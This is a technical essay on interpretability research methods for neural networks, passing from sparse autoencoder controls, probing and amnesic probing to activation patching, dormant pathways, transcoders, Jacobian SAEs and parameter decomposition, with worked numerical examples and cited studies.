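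The same idea gives a measure for individual latents. Let $F$ record whether a latent fires and $T$ the current token. The token's share in explaining the firing is

$$u = 1 - \frac{H(F \mid T)}{H(F)}$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If the latent fires on every "Thursday" and nowhere else, $u = 1$. Now take a latent for "the" in mathematical text. Suppose 5 per cent of tokens are "the" and 2 per cent of those are in mathematical text. Then $H(F) = 0.0114$ and $H(F \mid T) = 0.05 \times 0.141 = 0.0071$, so $u$ is about 0.38. Both latents have a token entropy of zero, but $u$ shows that most of the uncertainty about the second one depends on context. The estimate needs held-out text, because a lookup table fits rare tokens too easily.

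### Checking a single latent

These tests can be combined into a procedure for one latent. Dooms and Wilhelm have used the third step, but nobody seems to have tried the whole sequence.

1. Divide the text in two. Describe the latent from one half and run all tests on the other.
2. Calculate $u$, the share of the firing that the current token explains.
3. Take a passage that activates the latent strongly and give the network only its last token, then the last two, and so on, until the latent reaches 90 per cent of its original activation.
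4. Invent matched concepts with an arbitrary rule, and see how well the best latent detects them.
5. Retrain the SAE in all four combinations of weights and text, with several seeds each. In every new dictionary, find the latent that best detects the described concept on the first half of the text, and score it on the second.

The last step has to match latents by where they fire, because the vectors of different networks aren't comparable. The repeated seeds matter because many latents don't reappear even when only the seed changes.

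Dooms and Wilhelm list a latent for the word "told" in an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The current token should explain almost all of this latent's firing, and the word alone should activate it fully. For the fourth step, the researcher picks other words of the same frequency. If most of them have their own latents, the selectivity for "told" is close to zero.

The second latent comes from a tokenised SAE for the same layer. According to Dooms and Wilhelm, it fires only when the current token has already appeared earlier in the text. The current token should explain little of this, since almost any token can be repeated. In the third step, the latent should not fire until the shortened passage is long enough to include the earlier occurrence. In the fourth, the researcher can give every token a random partner of similar frequency and mark the positions where the partner appeared earlier.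 This relation has the same form as repetition, but nothing in training would have led the network to learn it. A token's partner will have appeared earlier less often than the token itself, so the test needs equal numbers of positive examples for both relations.

This example of the fifth step uses real passages with their tokens shuffled as the surrogate text. The scores below are invented to show a plausible outcome, and chance is 0.5.

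| Text used to train the SAE | "told": trained weights | "told": random weights | Repetition: trained weights | Repetition: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Shuffled | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The latent for "told" would need only a consistent vector for each token, as in the random Pythia models, so it could appear even if the network were untrained and the text were out of order.

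Detecting repetition is different because the network has to compare the current token with earlier ones. In a random network, attention may mix an earlier "told" into the activation for a later "told", which strengthens the direction for that word. But each repeated word would strengthen its own direction, so no single latent would detect repetition in general. A training effect of 0.37 would be good evidence of learned computation.

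The interaction for this latent is only 0.02, because shuffling a passage leaves its repeated words in it. A small interaction therefore doesn't mean that little was learned. If the researcher instead drew tokens uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a token in a 128-token passage would repeat an earlier one only about once in 800 positions. An SAE trained on such text would be unlikely to develop the latent, and the interaction would probably be large, even though the network and the latent tested were the same.

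## Whether the model uses what was found

A latent that detects repeated tokens could pass every control so far. It could work on held-out text, leave arbitrary word pairs undetected and disappear when a researcher randomises the network's weights. Later layers might still ignore it. To see why, split the network at the layer under study:

$$h = f(x), \qquad \text{output} = g(h)$$

As before, $f$ is everything up to that layer and $g$ is everything after it. The controls change the text, the weights inside $f$, the labels or the reading tool, and their scores don't depend on $g$. Those scores would stay the same even if $g$ ignored the latent's direction. Causal editing is the only usual SAE score that involves running $g$, and partly random SAEs sometimes matched trained ones on it.

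A difference between trained and random networks makes it more likely that the model uses what was found, because training adjusts $f$ only according to how $f$ affects the final predictions. But training also leaves by-products, such as the nine unused directions in the layer that approximated $x^2$.

### Readable properties that the model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them with the task. Others saw the same number of ordinary examples. Probes then had to tell past from present on separate sentences, where guessing would score 50 per cent. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probes scored 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after ordinary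 training. Results were similar when the probes had to tell singular from plural subjects and objects.

Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent.

The same researchers built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. This letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. An untrained network would probably preserve the letter too, so the experiment is better evidence that networks retain irrelevant information than that they learn to represent it.

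Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's representations and measuring how much worse the model performs. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's last layer, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none did much better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, which it had done correctly about 94 per cent of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

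| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted: property removed | Words predicted: random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, fine-grained | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
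| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes easily found where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The test was also easy, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT made some use of the information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, but with so few properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant.

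The removal method was crude, taking out up to 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations for grammatical links. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. For grammatical links and fine-grained parts of speech, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the original method gave no evidence that the model uses either property.

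They then tried two methods that remove at most one direction per label. Mean projection removes the direction between each label's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use.

| Property | Mean projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Parts of speech, fine-grained | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
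| Parts of speech, coarse | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than originally reported. The loss from removing grammatical links shrinks from 87 points to 15 or 7. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries.

### Important properties that are hard to see

The opposite error is to miss something the network does use. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that networks represent some features much more strongly than others even after learning all of them. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network from that work that classifies its input by two properties, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network gets both right on new inputs, and its last step is a linear classification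 for both. Yet in the layer just before that step, the linear property explains over 50 per cent of the variance and the nonlinear one about 5 per cent.

An SAE could therefore omit the hard property and still explain about 95 per cent of the variance. PCA has the same bias, since its leading components separate the inputs by the easy property and barely reflect the hard one.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A nonlinear property can also take several forms that no linear map converts into one another, which spreads its variance over more directions.

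Interventions don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually use the same biased tools to choose what to change. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step is systematic, but no simple probe could read the intermediate results. Such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, which may be a reason to expect real networks to use simpler formats.

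### Reading a direction and changing it

A more direct test of use is to change a property inside the network and observe the output. But the vector that best reads a property is generally not the one that best changes it. Suppose an activation contains an amount $a$ of one feature and $b$ of another, along directions that are not at right angles:

$$h = a\,(1, 0) + b\,(0.6, 0.8)$$

The probe $w = (1, -0.75)$ recovers $a$ exactly, since $w \cdot h = a$ for any value of $b$. Raising $a$ by 1 without changing $b$ requires adding $(1, 0)$ to $h$. Adding $w$ instead raises $a$ by 1.56 and lowers $b$ by 0.94. A researcher who steers with $w$ will see the effects of both changes and may attribute them all to the first feature.

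An edit can also have the expected effect even if the network never learned the property. For example, an SAE may find a latent for the citation format invented after the network's training, with a vector that is roughly the sum of the network's vectors for brackets, numbers and dates. Strengthening this latent could make the network write something like a citation, even though the network has learned only the brackets, numbers and dates that the format causes to appear together. Adding their three vectors separately would produce roughly the same activation, so the edit can't show that the network represents the format itself.

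### Patching through a dormant pathway

Activation patching copies part of an activation from one run of the network into another. To copy only the component along a direction $v$ of length one, from input $A$ to input $B$, a researcher computes

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Even if the output changes to match $A$, the network may not store the relevant information along $v$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that $v$ may be the sum of two parts. The disconnected part varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The dormant part would affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs. Patching along $v$ uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part, which changes the output.

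For example, suppose a small network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the third value plus twice the second, which equals $x$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 1)$. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$. The patch fully reproduces the output for an input of 5, even though the output doesn't depend on the first value and the second is always zero on normal inputs.

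Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John giving something away, the model prefers "Mary" as the recipient. To find where the model stores the order of the names, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. Patching along a direction in the layer-8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Patching the MLP's entire activation slightly increased the preference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a patch can work even if the MLP has learned nothing.

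A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5 per cent after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads could not read. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream because earlier layers can't bypass it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can reject a correct explanation. In the tiny network, the third hidden value carries the signal. But when the part of its direction that has no effect on the output is removed, patching keeps only 20 per cent of its effect. The misleading direction $v$ keeps 40 per cent, so the test wrongly ranks $v$ above the correct direction. Rescaling what remains to length one doesn't help,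 because both directions then keep their full effect.

The result for the entire MLP activation in GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. If the MLP normally supplied the order of the names, copying all of its activation should change the answer too, unless other parts of the activation cancelled the effect.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence too weak, because patching along the MLP direction reversed the model's choice in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues found stronger effects in GPT-2 XL, where patches changed the facts the model recalled, but they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts.

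### How often interventions mislead

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that common interventions, including DAS and SAE reconstruction, produce activations unlike the network's normal ones. The difference is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it can also activate pathways that normal inputs never use.

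To measure the risk, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes with the three more visible kinds of pathway got most of their effect from the planted pathways. Measuring how far the edited activation lay from its nearest normal neighbours was worse than chance at identifying these cases, because the misleading edits tended to be closer to normal activations.

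These figures show what DAS does when such pathways exist, but they don't measure how common the pathways are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the leading principal components, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B was about 30 per cent on one task, matching verbs to their subjects. Their check often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule out such pathways.

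Like a probe, the search for a place to intervene can be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the linear map in DAS with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear version reached 100 per cent accuracy on the task with two names, even in Pythia models with random weights that couldn't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to this accuracy only once the model was fully trained. A randomised network is therefore a useful control for interventions as well as for probes.

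### Training a dictionary on its effects

Interventions test a structure after a researcher has found it. Some newer methods instead use the network's computation to decide what to look for.

End-to-end SAEs, which date from 2024, replace the reconstruction error with the change in the model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat h)\big) + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

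Here $p(\cdot \mid h)$ is the model's prediction from the original activation and $p(\cdot \mid \hat h)$ is its prediction from the SAE's reconstruction. For the layer that approximates $x^2$, only the direction along the output weights affects this loss, so representing the nine unused directions does not lower it. Using more latents for a short stretch of a curve can also lower the loss if that stretch is crucial to the output.

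Combined latents remain a problem because one latent for "red square" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "red" and "square", and both options leave the predictions unchanged. The loss also depends only on the final predictions, so a reconstruction could produce the right predictions through a dormant pathway. A variant that also matches the activations of later layers reduces this risk.

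*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a transcoder as a much wider MLP with a sparse hidden layer, trained to give the same output as one of the model's MLPs for the same input. Because only the output has to match, training doesn't push the transcoder to reproduce unused directions among the original's hidden neurons. But training still encourages it to combine properties, because one latent can produce the joint effect of "red" and "square" at a lower penalty than two.

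### A layer that only rotates a curve

Transcoders can also pick up structure that the layer doesn't use. Suppose a layer's inputs lie on a complicated curve, and all the layer does is rotate them:

$$h' = Rh$$

The layer would rotate points off the curve in exactly the same way. An ordinary SAE nevertheless divides the curve into short pieces, each with its own latent, and approximates $h$ by $\sum_j z_j d_j$ (leaving out the constant vector). A transcoder can use the same latents and rotate their dictionary vectors. Since a rotation doesn't change lengths,

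$$\Big\lVert Rh - \sum_j z_j\,R d_j \Big\rVert = \Big\lVert h - \sum_j z_j\,d_j \Big\rVert$$

The transcoder has the same error and sparsity penalty as the SAE, so whatever favours short pieces of the curve in the SAE also favours them in the transcoder. Crosscoders, which use one set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once, fail in the same way because they can reconstruct $h$ with the vectors $d_j$ and $h'$ with the vectors $R d_j$.

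An end-to-end SAE would leave out the curve if later layers ignored both coordinates. But if later layers use the coordinates separately, the SAE still has to reproduce their effects for points on the curve, and latents for short pieces of the curve may be the sparsest way to do so.

### Jacobian SAEs and the random-network test

Farnik and colleagues train two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output latent $s_{y,i}$ changes when an input latent $s_{x,j}$ changes slightly. Their loss adds a penalty on its entries to the two reconstruction errors:

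$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|$$

The penalty favours dictionaries in which each output latent depends on few input latents. The input and output dictionaries are both TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ latents firing, so at most $32^2 = 1{,}024$ entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero for any token. With a suitable penalty weight $\lambda$, far fewer entries were large than with ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and auto-interpretability scores were about the same.

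A small Jacobian entry describes only the effect of a small change, but most of the relationships were close to linear. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input latent by 1 (a typical value is 2.5), the Jacobian predicted the size of the output's change almost exactly for 97.7 per cent of pairs.

They also repeated the experiment on Pythia models with random weights. The Jacobians were substantially sparser for the trained models, with both ordinary SAEs and Jacobian SAEs, and the new penalty made a much bigger difference for the trained models. Training has a clear effect on this measure, unlike on the auto-interpretability scores of Heap and colleagues, though Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

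One reason for caution is the use of fixed thresholds to count large Jacobian entries. If a random network's output latents were ten times larger, all its Jacobian entries would be too, although the same inputs would matter. A fair comparison needs latents of similar size in both networks, or a measure of sparsity that doesn't depend on size.

Training a Jacobian SAE can favor a dictionary that suits the MLP's computation over an equally accurate one that doesn't. But the SAE still has to reconstruct the activations, so it must represent unused directions too. It also fails on the rotated curve, because each piece of the curve can have one input latent connected to one output latent, which makes the Jacobian very sparse. Similarly, a combined latent for "red square" at the input can connect to a combined latent at the output. The method covers only one MLP at a time.

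### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights instead of the activations, avoids the problem with the rotated curve. For the layer that rotates its input, the components must add up to $R$, which contains no information about the curve. An SAE can add a latent for every piece of the curve, but in two dimensions $R$ can't be the sum of hundreds of components that each perform the full rotation for one piece.

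The same requirement helps with the other examples. If later layers process colour and shape with separate weights, a component for "red square" would have to contain parts of both mechanisms, which the preference for simple components discourages. Unused directions in an activation need no component of their own, because the method is meant to explain what the weights do to the output.

The data can still lead to wrong results, since the method could merge two mechanisms into one component if they are always needed together. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* tested the approach on toy networks with known mechanisms, so the components could be checked against them.
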